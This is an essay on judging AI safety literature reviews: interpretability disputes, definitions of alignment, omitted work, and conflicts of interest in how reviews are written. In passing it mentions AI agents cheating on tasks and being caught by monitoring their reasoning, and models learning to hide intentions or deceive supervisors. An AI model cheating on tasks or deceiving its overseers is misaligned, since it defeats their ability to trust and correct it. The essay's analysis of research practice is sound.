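| Researchers look for the mechanism behind one task in Chinchilla, a large language model | Hendrycks and Hiscott: months of work gave only a partial explanation | The approach works on large models, but it is expensive and found only part of the mechanism |

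The essayists' facts are mostly accurate, but they leave out the qualification that would weaken their argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not mention the search for the hidden flaw, although it is among the best evidence against them. The third row also shows why the Google DeepMind report is not a neutral reference. Shah, Nanda and Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote the Chinchilla study, and they describe its success first. A reader who wants to know what a study found should read it, using two descriptions by people with opposite interests to decide what to look for.

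### When insiders report against their own agenda

Google DeepMind's reversal on sparse autoencoders is stronger evidence than an outsider's criticism of the same method, because its researchers had published many papers on sparse autoencoders and bad results lowered the value of that work. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the researchers found the results disappointing, and sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed. Hendrycks and Hiscott are critics of the agenda, so readers should check the team's own account before relying on their summary.

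The result is also weaker evidence about the method than the word "baseline" might suggest. The baseline was likely a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to recognise one concept in a model's internal signals. Probes work well when people know what they are looking for, as they do with harmful intent. Shah and colleagues think such methods probably suffice for many known dangers, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label. A poor result on harmful intent therefore counts heavily against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but less against using them for exploration.

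Researchers who report a result candidly in one place may omit it in another. The Google DeepMind report, which Nanda co-wrote, came out in April 2025, a month after the announcement. In it, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders are expensive, lose information and produce some units that nobody can interpret, and they rate the confidence the method provides as low. But they do not mention the comparison that the method lost, and they cite a blog post from another group whose title says that sparse autoencoders beat baselines on a real-world task.

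This section may have been finished earlier, though the bibliography includes at least one other item from March 2025. Whatever the reason, a newcomer who relied on the company's main safety document would have missed its researchers' most informative recent finding about the method.

Insiders who change their minds also have interests. A team moving to new work has a reason to stress the failure of its old work, if only to justify the move. That incentive is usually weaker than the incentive to defend years of published papers, so a reversal still deserves extra weight.

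### A company on its competitors

A frontier lab's account of other labs is a good place to look for framing, since it competes with them for customers, staff and reputation. Shah and colleagues compare their approach with those of Anthropic and OpenAI in three sentences near the end of the introduction. They write that theirs is most similar to Anthropic's but puts "significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security". They say OpenAI focuses on automating alignment research, which they themselves regard as a way to speed up the work rather than its main aim.

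The tone is polite, and the disagreement with OpenAI is real and readers can evaluate it. But the evidence is old. For Anthropic they cite a 2023 statement of its views, and for OpenAI a 2022 blog post whose first author, Jan Leike, had since moved to Anthropic. They compare their 2025 plan with what the two competitors had published at least two years earlier, but use the present tense for all three.

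Their own bibliography includes newer documents. Seventy-five pages after the comparison, they discuss a 2025 paper in which OpenAI researchers monitored AI agents' written reasoning and caught far more cheating on tasks than they did by watching the agents' actions alone. The bibliography also includes Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2025 work on filters. Google DeepMind may still have put more emphasis on monitoring and security than the others, but a comparison with documents from 2022 and 2023 can't establish that. OpenAI's staff in 2025 would have had good reason to reject the description.

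A company's omissions about itself also matter. Shah and colleagues discuss the danger from less careful rivals in their section on limitations, but not whether Google DeepMind's own management would accept the cost of the measures they propose. When they announced the report on an online forum, one commenter liked the plan but thought that safety at the company depended less on good plans than on whether its leaders would support moderately costly steps. The commenter later added that the same was true of Anthropic.

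The comment is an impression, given without evidence by someone who had read little beyond the report's long summary, so it deserves less weight than a detailed technical document. It is still useful because it raises a question that employees would find awkward to answer in a company publication. Readers can look for outside evidence on that question, such as whether the company has ever delayed a release or spent money on safety that its competitors did not.

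In the same discussion, another commenter objected that amplified oversight assumes that the AI systems helping the human judge are already trying to find the truth. A defender replied that researchers design debates between AI systems so that honesty is a winning strategy, but agreed that the judge has to want the truth. Objections like this often get fuller answers in a forum than in a review, so it is worth reading the comments before deciding that authors have ignored their critics.

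### How a definition can favour one agenda

Framing can start with the definition of the subject. In their International Conference on Machine Learning paper *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings of "alignment" and ask what is supposed to be aligned and with what.

Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if using it creates or worsens undesirable social trends, such as inequality or polarisation. Under takeover avoidance, the concern is that a future system far more capable than today's will pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

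The same piece of work can be progress under one meaning and a setback under another. For example, making chatbots invent fewer facts improves task reliability and is socially useful because fewer users are misinformed. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object that the change makes the system more competent, and perhaps better at deceiving its supervisors. Similarly, training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable may please users while teaching it to hide its intentions.

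A review's ranking can depend on how its introduction defines alignment. Training models on human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers. If alignment is defined as task reliability, much of that work is plainly alignment research. A reviewer who defined it as avoiding AI takeover might class some of the work as ordinary product development, and conclude from the same papers that the companies do much less alignment research.

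Jha and colleagues also have positions to defend. Their paper cites a 2024 forum post, co-written by Tushita Jha, that made an earlier version of the argument. Rory Svarc works at Arb Research, which compiled the Shallow review, though the argument doesn't obviously benefit Arb. The paper's evidence is a bigger weakness than these connections. Jha and colleagues ask people who think the three aims rarely conflict for positive arguments, but their own case consists of plausible examples. They list as an open research question how often reducing invented facts also makes a model better at scheming.

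Jha and colleagues give examples that show the aims sometimes conflict, but not that conflict is common. They also mention work that serves several aims at once, such as removing harmful material from training data.

The simplest check is to replace a review's definition with another and see which agendas move up or down. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned only if it knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this covers only some of what other researchers mean by alignment. Their definition suits a plan about systems that might deceive their makers, but it rules out misalignment that comes from the developer's own intentions. If a company builds a recommendation system to maximise clicks, and the system does so by making its users more extreme, it has not gone against the company's intent. Under a definition based on social judiciousness,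 the system would be misaligned, and research on it would belong in the chapter on alignment.

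## Finding omitted work through disputes between research communities

Readers can compare how a review describes rival agendas, but a newcomer can't tell when the review leaves work out. The researchers whose work is missing usually notice, so the best places to look for omissions are their own reviews, public complaints and comments beneath that review.

### Comparing two reference lists

The reader needs a second review of the same topic, preferably by people who publish in different places or disagree with the first review's authors. The overlap of the two reference lists is:

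overlap = references in both lists ÷ all distinct references in the two lists

Suppose Review A cites 100 works, Review B cites 60, and 20 works appear in both. The lists contain 140 distinct works (100 + 60 − 20), so the overlap is 20 ÷ 140, or 14%. The overlap can never reach 100% when the lists differ in length. Even if A cited everything in B, it would be only 60%. The share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one is therefore a useful measure, and here it is 20 ÷ 60, or a third.

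A low overlap doesn't show which review is at fault, and the percentage matters less than the specific titles. In the example, 40 works appear only in Review B, and Review A may have wrongly left them out. If 12 of the 40 also appear in a third review whose authors belong to neither camp, the reader should ask about those 12 first.

Two communities may use different words for the same problem, so a search using A's terms will mostly return works that A already cites. The reader should search again with terms from the titles of works that only B cites.

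Comparing bibliographies cannot find research that was never published. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications. He said that researchers avoided some projects because they expected to be refused permission to publish. This is one anonymous account, but if it is accurate, some of the missing work was never available to cite.

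### Scope, ignorance and hostility

Once a reader finds a missing work, the next step is to ask why it is missing. Omissions have three common causes, which call for different responses.

Some omissions follow from a review's declared scope. The 2025 Shallow review, for example, states in its introduction that it leaves out misuse and policy. A declared limit is acceptable if the authors apply it evenly and keep their conclusions within it. A review that excludes forum posts shouldn't conclude that few people work on a topic discussed mainly in forums.

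Authors probably did not know about the missing work if it appeared at conferences they don't attend or under a term they don't use. The simplest test is to tell them about it. Authors who did not know of a relevant paper will usually add it or give a reason for leaving it out.

Hostility means the authors knew of the work and left it out, or cited it only to dismiss it, because they dislike the agenda or the people behind it. It is the hardest cause to establish. If the authors have cited the work elsewhere, they knew of it, but they may honestly have thought it irrelevant to the review. Hostility becomes a better explanation when they exclude a whole community's work by a standard they don't apply to their own work.

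### The dispute over interpretability

In 2023 Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued in an online post that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community had cut themselves off from the rest of the field and, as a result, had reinvented or renamed existing work. He had often heard senior members of the community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

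One of Casper's examples is polysemanticity, the term safety researchers use when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. They use "superposition" for the way a network packs many concepts into fewer neurons. Casper pointed out that other machine-learning researchers had been studying a very similar problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012. A 2016 paper had described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their representations as being in "superposition". According to Casper, an influential 2020 paper led by Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, mentioned the work on entanglement but cited none of it. Casper acknowledged that a 2022 paper from the same circle discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

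Casper's other main example is program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program that performs a given task. He argued that guessing what algorithm a network follows is a form of program synthesis, a long-studied subject with textbooks that explain why it is hard. Researchers outside the safety community had also built tools that turn neural networks into decision trees or short programs. He concluded that safety researchers were likely to run into known obstacles while neglecting tools that might help.

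Some replies supported him. One commenter added another possible case, research by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on testing whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a network. It looked similar to causal scrubbing, a method for checking explanations that safety researchers had developed, apparently without engaging with the earlier work in any depth.

Others thought Casper had overstated his case. One called the link with program synthesis possible but "far from obvious", and much too weak to count as reinvention. Another noted that safety researchers had already compared their task to reverse engineering compiled software, and that Neel Nanda had consulted an expert on it. Casper replied that these comparisons had not led to new methods.

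The second critic also distinguished between groups in one field using different words for similar things, which is normal, and a group wasting effort because it is isolated, which is a problem. This distinction applies to any complaint about omitted work. Showing that isolation has wasted effort requires a specific example, such as a result claimed as new although an earlier paper already contained it. Casper had said earlier in the exchange that the two vocabularies had confused and limited him personally, but the critic wanted more detail. Casper's entanglement example nearly meets the critic's standard because it has dates and named papers. The program synthesis example is weaker evidence because it shows only a resemblance between two problems.

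Another exchange in the thread shows why the reader should open the supposedly missing work. A commenter linked to academic research and complained that forum researchers working on a new theory of causality had ignored it. Someone followed the link and could not find the forum's theory there. The first commenter then explained that the two were different approaches to the same question. A review that omitted the academic work would still have a gap, but its authors would not be passing off an old result as new.

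Casper also had an interest in the dispute. The post refers six times to a 2022 survey of interpretability that he co-wrote. He supports the charge of narrowness by noting that only one of the survey's 21 subsections dealt with circuits, the safety community's favourite topic, and only four were largely about that community's work. That baseline reflects choices he and his co-authors made. In his favour, he thanked Olah and Nanda, two leading members of the community he was criticising, for discussions and comments.

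### Two communities with one name

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) belong to the older community, natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language. Their paper *Mechanistic?* describes the same split and finds four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. Two define the term by method, as research that identifies cause and effect inside a network or as any research that looks inside one. The other two define it by community, as work by the community that grew up around AI safety or as any interpretability research.

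They trace the confusion to a move from image models to language models. NLP researchers were publishing studies of the insides of language models by 2016 and held a popular workshop on the topic from 2018. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish his work on image models, where his approach was new, from saliency maps. When he and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers there were already using similar methods. Many newcomers then learned the history from guides whose reading lists began in 2021 or 2022.

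Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's guide to the field credited the patching of internal signals to a 2022 paper, although two papers from 2020 had already applied it to neural networks. A review that relied on the guide would have repeated the mistake unintentionally.

They also quote public complaints by NLP researchers. In one, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, wrote that a 2023 paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks had ignored about five years of relevant work. His description fits the paper that introduced representation engineering, the method Hendrycks has since promoted over mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers have therefore accused both sides of that debate of ignoring earlier work.

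Each community was unaware of work by the other. Until mid-2023, safety-minded researchers mostly shared their results on forums, in private chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know that this work existed. The main NLP association also had rules on preprints, since relaxed, that discouraged outsiders from submitting papers.

Transformer repeats three explanations that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave in 2023 for why safety researchers outside universities rarely published at academic conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. None of these involves hostility, but Naomi Saphra told the magazine that academics had viewed researchers concerned with existential risk with the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them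 to a religion.

The two accounts are not independent, because Transformer interviewed Saphra and quoted her paper. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also funded the Shallow review and has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article criticizes a field that its funder supports, which makes it somewhat more credible. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite at least seven of their own papers, some as examples of work that came first. They assigned papers to communities by the lead authors' background and contacts, and others might assign them differently. They also credit the newer community with much of the field's recent popularity.

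*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers some evidence on whether citation practices have changed. Casper co-wrote it with others including Nanda and Geiger, whose work a commenter had said safety researchers were neglecting. In the introduction, Sharkey and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the inconsistent use of the term "mechanistic interpretability", and they list Casper's 2022 survey among earlier reviews. They trace the discovery of polysemantic neurons to papers from 2015 onwards, including two that predate the safety community's, and the underlying idea to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. They also give separate sections to probes and to models designed to be easier to interpret, which Casper had said safety researchers neglected.

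In these pages, a broad group of authors cited a wide range of work. It is uncertain whether the criticism caused this, since researchers from outside the safety community also helped write the review. The passage on neurons still uses the newer word, "polysemantic", and does not mention entanglement. One review also cannot show how ordinary research papers cite earlier work. A better test would sample safety papers on superposition from before and after 2023 and count how many cite any work on entanglement.

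### Measuring the gap between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, unaccountable decisions and the exploitation of workers, mostly in systems already in use. Some of them argue that safety researchers' concern with future catastrophe takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Some safety researchers complain that recommendations for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to implement. Each community therefore has reasons, good or bad, to leave the other's work out of its reviews.

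Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the divide between the two fields. They selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed, then labelled authors based on their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same field.

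Part of that result comes from the way Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels. Two people who write a paper together both take on its keywords, so collaborating makes them more likely to have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. Shuffling separates the labels from the papers they came from, so the comparison cannot correct for this effect.

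Roytburg and Miller also do not explain in their methods section how they handled mixed authors when calculating the 83.1%. An author counts as pure safety only if all their papers are about safety, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper. Every tie across the divide must involve a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of those counted. The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% figure is a poor guide to its size.

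They also report that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and conclude that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so almost any co-authorship network of this shape would show similar dependence, whatever its members studied.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citation, and they acknowledge that people can read each other's work without writing together. Their results therefore suggest where omissions are likely, but they did not count any. They want the two fields to merge more closely, and they address the paper to a conference founded to combine them, so a wide gap supports their case. They also say that international AI safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. That edition did address bias, so the complaint fits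 the 2026 edition better.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from their earlier collection, with additions from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score of 1 or 2 as low.

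| Result | Engagement | Combination of ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the disengagement score also includes papers that cite the other field in passing and papers with no reason to mention it. A paper on the mathematics of sparse autoencoders, for example, may have no need to cite research on hiring discrimination. The share of papers that never refer to the other field is a clearer measure, and it was 75% in ethics and 60% in safety. It is hard to know whether these shares are unusual without the same figures for other pairs of neighbouring fields.

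The authors checked 272 of the scores themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At first it was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own judgement if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then their judgements were no longer independent of the model's.

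Only 100 of the checked papers came from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong elsewhere. The disengaged share would fall only to about 93.5%, but the three small groups combined would grow by 40%. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any comparison among the small groups.

The title page lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh's affiliations with both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University. A company might prefer a cooperative field to one that confronts it, but readers can check for this bias because the annotated papers and code are public. The authors' allegiance to "critical bridging", which they recommend, matters more. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, because its meaning was unclear. They concede that it is a natural candidate for bridging, so including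 it might have made the gap look smaller.

The most useful result for explaining an omission is the number of confrontational papers. There were 32, fewer than 1% of the total, and 26 of them came from ethics. Open hostility is rare in published papers, though some may occur on social media and in forums, which the study did not cover. An omission could still come from either hostility or ignorance.

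The study also suggests where to look for omitted work, since both fields study how to explain AI decisions, make benchmarks trustworthy and govern AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper reporting that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. A safety review that recommended such methods without mentioning this finding would omit a result that directly affects its recommendation.

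### How *AI Safety for Everyone* redraws the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* in response to accounts centred on existential risk, which they thought had overlooked decades of engineering work on reliable systems. Their own database search could also miss work, because it returned only papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. A study of discrimination by hiring software would not have appeared if it used none of these words.

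They then removed papers whose stated motivation did not include the need for safe AI algorithms, and papers too closely tied to one application. Each rule is defensible and openly stated, but a reviewer with different commitments could have defended different rules.

Their commitments also influenced how they interpreted the 383 papers that remained. They relate research on noisy data to reliability engineering and research on attacks to cybersecurity, and conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practices. Papers about existential risk fall into the smallest of their eight groups, "undesirable behaviour". A reviewer who started from the Alignment Forum would probably have treated such papers as central and research on noisy data as ordinary engineering.

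The review is good evidence that indexed, mostly peer-reviewed research covers far more than catastrophe, but weaker evidence about what the field as a whole is or should be. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that existential risk remains an important subject. Their safety collection more than quadrupled when they added work from labs and individual researchers for the 2026 study. Some of the growth came from newer papers, but much of it came from work the first review's criteria had excluded.

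### When a comment is a correction and when it is promotion

The 2025 Shallow review invited readers to report large omissions and mistakes, and promised to fix them. One of the first replies was written on behalf of AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but overlooked ideas in alignment. The commenter reported that the three outputs listed in the company's entry had working links but invented titles. The entry also listed a critique of the company's work that apparently did not exist, with a placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced these items, and supplied a list of the company's real outputs.

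The compilers told another reader that they had written the review entirely themselves and had described how they used language models. The commenter pointed out that the errors in this entry raise doubts about the others, whatever caused them. A reader can estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of links. If 60 of the review's roughly 800 links all turn out to be correct, the true error rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one error in the sample about 95% of the time. Twenty correct links would rule out only rates above about 14%.

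AE Studio had an interest in this correction, which removed a criticism of its work, but that hardly matters because anyone could check the claim by following the links. After deleting the nonexistent critique, the compilers should still look for a real one, so that the entry is not more flattering than it ought to be.

Another commenter suggested his own post, which he thought shared the themes of an existing entry. It was about building limits into an AI system's goals so that the system treats too much of something as a problem, as the body does with food or heat. This request is harder to judge because nothing in the entry was false, and whether the themes match is a matter of opinion. Authors are often the first to notice that their work is missing, so dismissing such requests would preserve real omissions, but accepting all of them would favor people who read the forum and are willing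 to promote themselves.

A compiler can treat a request as a correction if it identifies an error that a stranger could confirm. Work that a commenter asks to add should meet the same written rule as the rest of the review, such as a date range and a definition of the agenda. The compiler should then search for other work that meets the rule, including work by people who did not comment, and add that too. The review had a gap if the commenter's post is the only one that qualifies, but if ten others also qualify, adding only the commenter's would give it an advantage over them.

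## Choosing authors and reviewers to limit bias

Someone planning a review can prevent some of the bias that readers could only detect afterwards. The planner has to choose who writes, who judges which part, who comments, who makes the final decisions and where to publish the review. Each choice protects against some kind of bias but has a drawback, usually lost time or expertise.

The table compares how four reviews chose their authors and reviewers. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote one of them, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, around a one-day conference that Singapore's government held in April 2025.

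| Review | Writers | Commenters | Last word | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 34 people, none of whom lists a frontier lab as employer | Government nominees, 24 senior advisers, 30 civil society groups, 18 companies | The chair, with the writing team | Government-owned report |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | A committee of eight academics, helped by writing coordinators | More than 100 conference participants | Not stated | Conference document |
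| Sharkey and colleagues | 29 interpretability researchers | Peer reviewers for a journal | Apollo Research on the text, a journal editor on acceptance | Preprint, then journal |
| Shallow review | Non-specialists at Arb Research | 34 named helpers, then forum readers | Arb Research | Forum and its own website |

### Who writes

The simplest way to keep a company's financial interest from biasing a review is to exclude its employees, but they know about internal tests and abandoned projects that outsiders never hear about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues tried to recover some of that knowledge by inviting companies to comment on a draft that outsiders had written.

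An author list usually shows only one of a person's jobs. Song and colleagues list Dan Hendrycks under xAI, which makes the Grok models, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists him under the Center for AI Safety. The first edition of the Consensus lists Max Tegmark under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the second lists him under the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Each man held both of his listed roles in 2025. A planner should ask prospective authors for every position they hold, because the listed one may not be the most relevant.

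Using non-specialists, as Arb Research did, protects against bias from allegiance as well as from money. It also takes little time. The Shallow review has about 80 entries, so at two hours each it took roughly 160 hours, or a month of one person's work. The review was less accurate as a result, and its AE Studio entry included invented titles. Non-specialists also have to rely on the people they are describing for explanations, and so can pick up allegiances they didn't start with.

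### What a mix of employers can and cannot do

Sharkey and colleagues came from 18 organisations, and Apollo Research had the most authors, with six of the 29. This mix reduces the influence of each employer's interest, but the authors still share an allegiance to interpretability. Readers would have had the same reason to doubt them on whether interpretability deserves more money than AI control if all 29 had worked for one university. A long author list also raises the expected share of self-citations, even without favouritism.

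People with different employers may still belong to the same circle. A group of doctoral students in social science collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and linked everyone who had written a paper together. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. The students calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people runs through a given person. Fewer than 10% of the authors had listed different institutions on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by this measure. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and companies.

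Two people with different employers on a title page may therefore have shared an office two years earlier. But the 60% figure exaggerates the importance of such moves, because authors who write more papers have more chances both to connect separate groups and to list a second employer. An author who appears on only one of the 200 papers has little chance to do either. So part of the link between changing employers and being central comes from writing more papers.

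The students also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners are themselves well connected. The students concluded that the companies were insular.

Readers of the study objected to its sample. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may give their university as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. Another reader thought the sample reflected what one community regards as its canon. The students, who had checked their choices against four reading lists, including the references in a textbook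 by Hendrycks, replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions, that they had wanted the practitioners' own canon, and that they planned to test a larger collection.

The second objection is more damaging here. Well-known researchers tend to write well-known papers together, so a canon will look better connected than the rest of the field. The study is good evidence that prominent AI safety researchers know one another and move between institutions, but it offers little evidence about the hundreds of less-known people a planner could recruit instead.

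A planner can check how independent a proposed team is by grouping people who are linked. Two people are linked if, in the past five years, they have written a paper together, worked for the same organisation or depended on the same funder. Suppose six candidates come from six organisations. P and Q have written a paper together, Q and R are former colleagues, one foundation funds both S and T, and U has no link to anyone. The title page will show six organisations, but the team has only three independent groups: P, Q and R; S and T; and U.

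This test misses shared allegiance among people who believe in the same method but have never met. To detect it, the planner can ask each candidate privately which research agenda they would fund first. If all six give the same answer, the team needs someone with a different view, even if its members work for different employers.

### Who judges which part

Medicine has stricter rules than any of the four reviews. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, bars some people from writing its reviews and limits what others may do (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020, *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*).

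Nobody can be an author if they work for a commercial organisation with a financial interest in the topic, or worked for one in the 36 months before the team registered the review's title. Owners of such organisations and holders of relevant patents cannot be authors either. People with lesser ties, such as consulting fees, shares or research funding, may take part if at least two-thirds of the team have no financial conflict and the first and last authors have none. Employees are excluded even if they would be a minority of the team.

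The ban would have excluded all thirty people who wrote Google DeepMind's report. It would also have excluded at least four of the interpretability review's 29 authors because they worked for Anthropic or Google DeepMind at the time. Some of them understand the methods better than almost anyone else, so excluding them would have been a loss. The ban makes more sense in medicine, where a company's trial results are usually public by the time a reviewer needs them and many qualified people have no tie to the manufacturer.

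Cochrane's recusal rule, which keeps authors from judging work in which they have an interest, suits AI safety better. Authors who took part in a study that the review could include may not decide whether the study qualifies, take data from it or rate its quality. They also may not set the review's overall criteria for including studies. Everyone who wrote the interpretability review presumably had a paper it could cite, so the rule would have barred them all from deciding what counted as relevant, and the team would have needed an outsider to do it.

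The rule against authors rating their own studies has two gaps. Authors may still rate a competitor's study, where the temptation to be unfair is greater. Macbeth and colleagues also require authors to declare non-financial interests, including published opinions, but these interests never prevent anyone from taking part. A field review can close both gaps by extending recusal to whole research agendas. The inventor of a method would explain how it works but would not judge it or its nearest rival.

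Cochrane's policy covers only material in the Cochrane Library, so it does not bind an AI company that publishes a review on its own site. The company could still adopt recusal. For example, staff who had worked on interpretability would let colleagues from another team write the conclusions of the interpretability chapter. This would reduce the effect of allegiance but would not change the employer's interest.

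Adversarial collaboration goes further than recusal by having two researchers who disagree design a study together. They agree in advance which results would count for each side, and often ask a neutral third person to arbitrate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method in the study of judgement. It also works for reviews. In 2009, Kahneman wrote a joint article on when expert intuition deserves trust with Gary Klein, who trusted it much more than he did.

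A researcher who uses sparse autoencoders and one who prefers representation engineering could write the interpretability chapter of an AI safety review together. They would first agree on a question, such as whether a tool detects harmful requests better than a simple probe when both are tested on data that neither researcher chose, and then look for studies that answer it. Each would quickly notice if the other presented only the weakest version of a method.

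The method is slow and needs two people who are willing to change their minds publicly. Opponents can also share an assumption that neither questions. Language researchers have complained that both the mechanistic camp and Hendrycks ignored their earlier work, and a chapter by those two sides could easily have left it out again. A third author from outside the dispute would help.

### Who comments

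Commenters can correct errors and supply knowledge that the writers lack, without controlling the text. For the International AI Safety Report, subject specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry representatives came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nominees gave "technical feedback only" and did not endorse any policy.

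The published list of countries and organisations behind the nominees includes China, India, Britain and the European Union but not the United States, where most of the leading labs are based. Judging by that list, American companies had a route into the process that their government did not use. Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the report, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employed one of its writers, so these reviewers were less separate from the writers than they appear.

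The report names its reviewers but does not print their comments beside their names, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company asked for a softer passage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Doing the same for AI safety would take some editing and might make company staff more guarded, but it would let readers check whether a company's comments concerned facts or tone.

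The Shallow review drew on people whose agendas it described. Its acknowledgements name 34 people, including Vanessa Kosoy, Steve Byrnes and John Wentworth, who each lead an agenda with its own entry. They are obvious people to ask about those agendas, but the acknowledgements do not match names to entries, so readers cannot tell whether an agenda's founder checked its entry or whether any critic read it. The compilers could add this information in a few minutes.

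### Who has the last word

In the International AI Safety Report, the writers use reviewers' feedback "where appropriate", and the chair has ultimate responsibility. This prevents a government or company from vetoing the text, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement.

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems that give answers without pursuing goals. He also sits on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose priorities include using such "non-agentic" systems as guardrails for AI agents. Many researchers without a tie to LawZero might choose that priority, but it is the first one to check for bias. A chair can reduce the problem by leaving decisions on such passages to a named deputy.

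Song and colleagues describe a process in which nobody had the final say. A committee of eight, including Bengio, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other lists of priorities, including documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All the conference participants received the draft, and the team revised it over several rounds of comments until it expressed "points of broad consensus". They mention no vote and no place to record dissent.

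Song and colleagues do not explain how the organisers chose participants. The Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI* page announced a plan to bring together 50 of "the best global minds", but more than 100 people from 11 countries came. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency, organised the conference, and two of its staff were also writing coordinators. Without published criteria, readers cannot tell whether the organisers invited a cross-section of the field or their own contacts. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the result a living document that still welcomes views from researchers elsewhere, but this helps people who were left out only if the editors act on what they send.

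The second edition kept all eight members of the steering committee and added six. One new member is Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier labs founded, so the companies gained a representative on the committee as well as among the commenters. Another is Lee Wan Sie, whose agency ran the 2025 conference. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on the text of both editions, and Casper also contributed to the other three reviews compared here.

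Seeking consensus protects a review from any single author's enthusiasm, but it can also remove contested work. If a third of the participants think an agenda is a dead end and the rest think it is vital, there is no broad consensus on it. The editors can drop the agenda or list it without a verdict, and both choices hide the disagreement that a funder most needs to know about. Song and colleagues leaned towards listing, since they tried to include the topics researchers suggested. Such a list shows which topics researchers work on, but gives readers little information about which ones they doubt.

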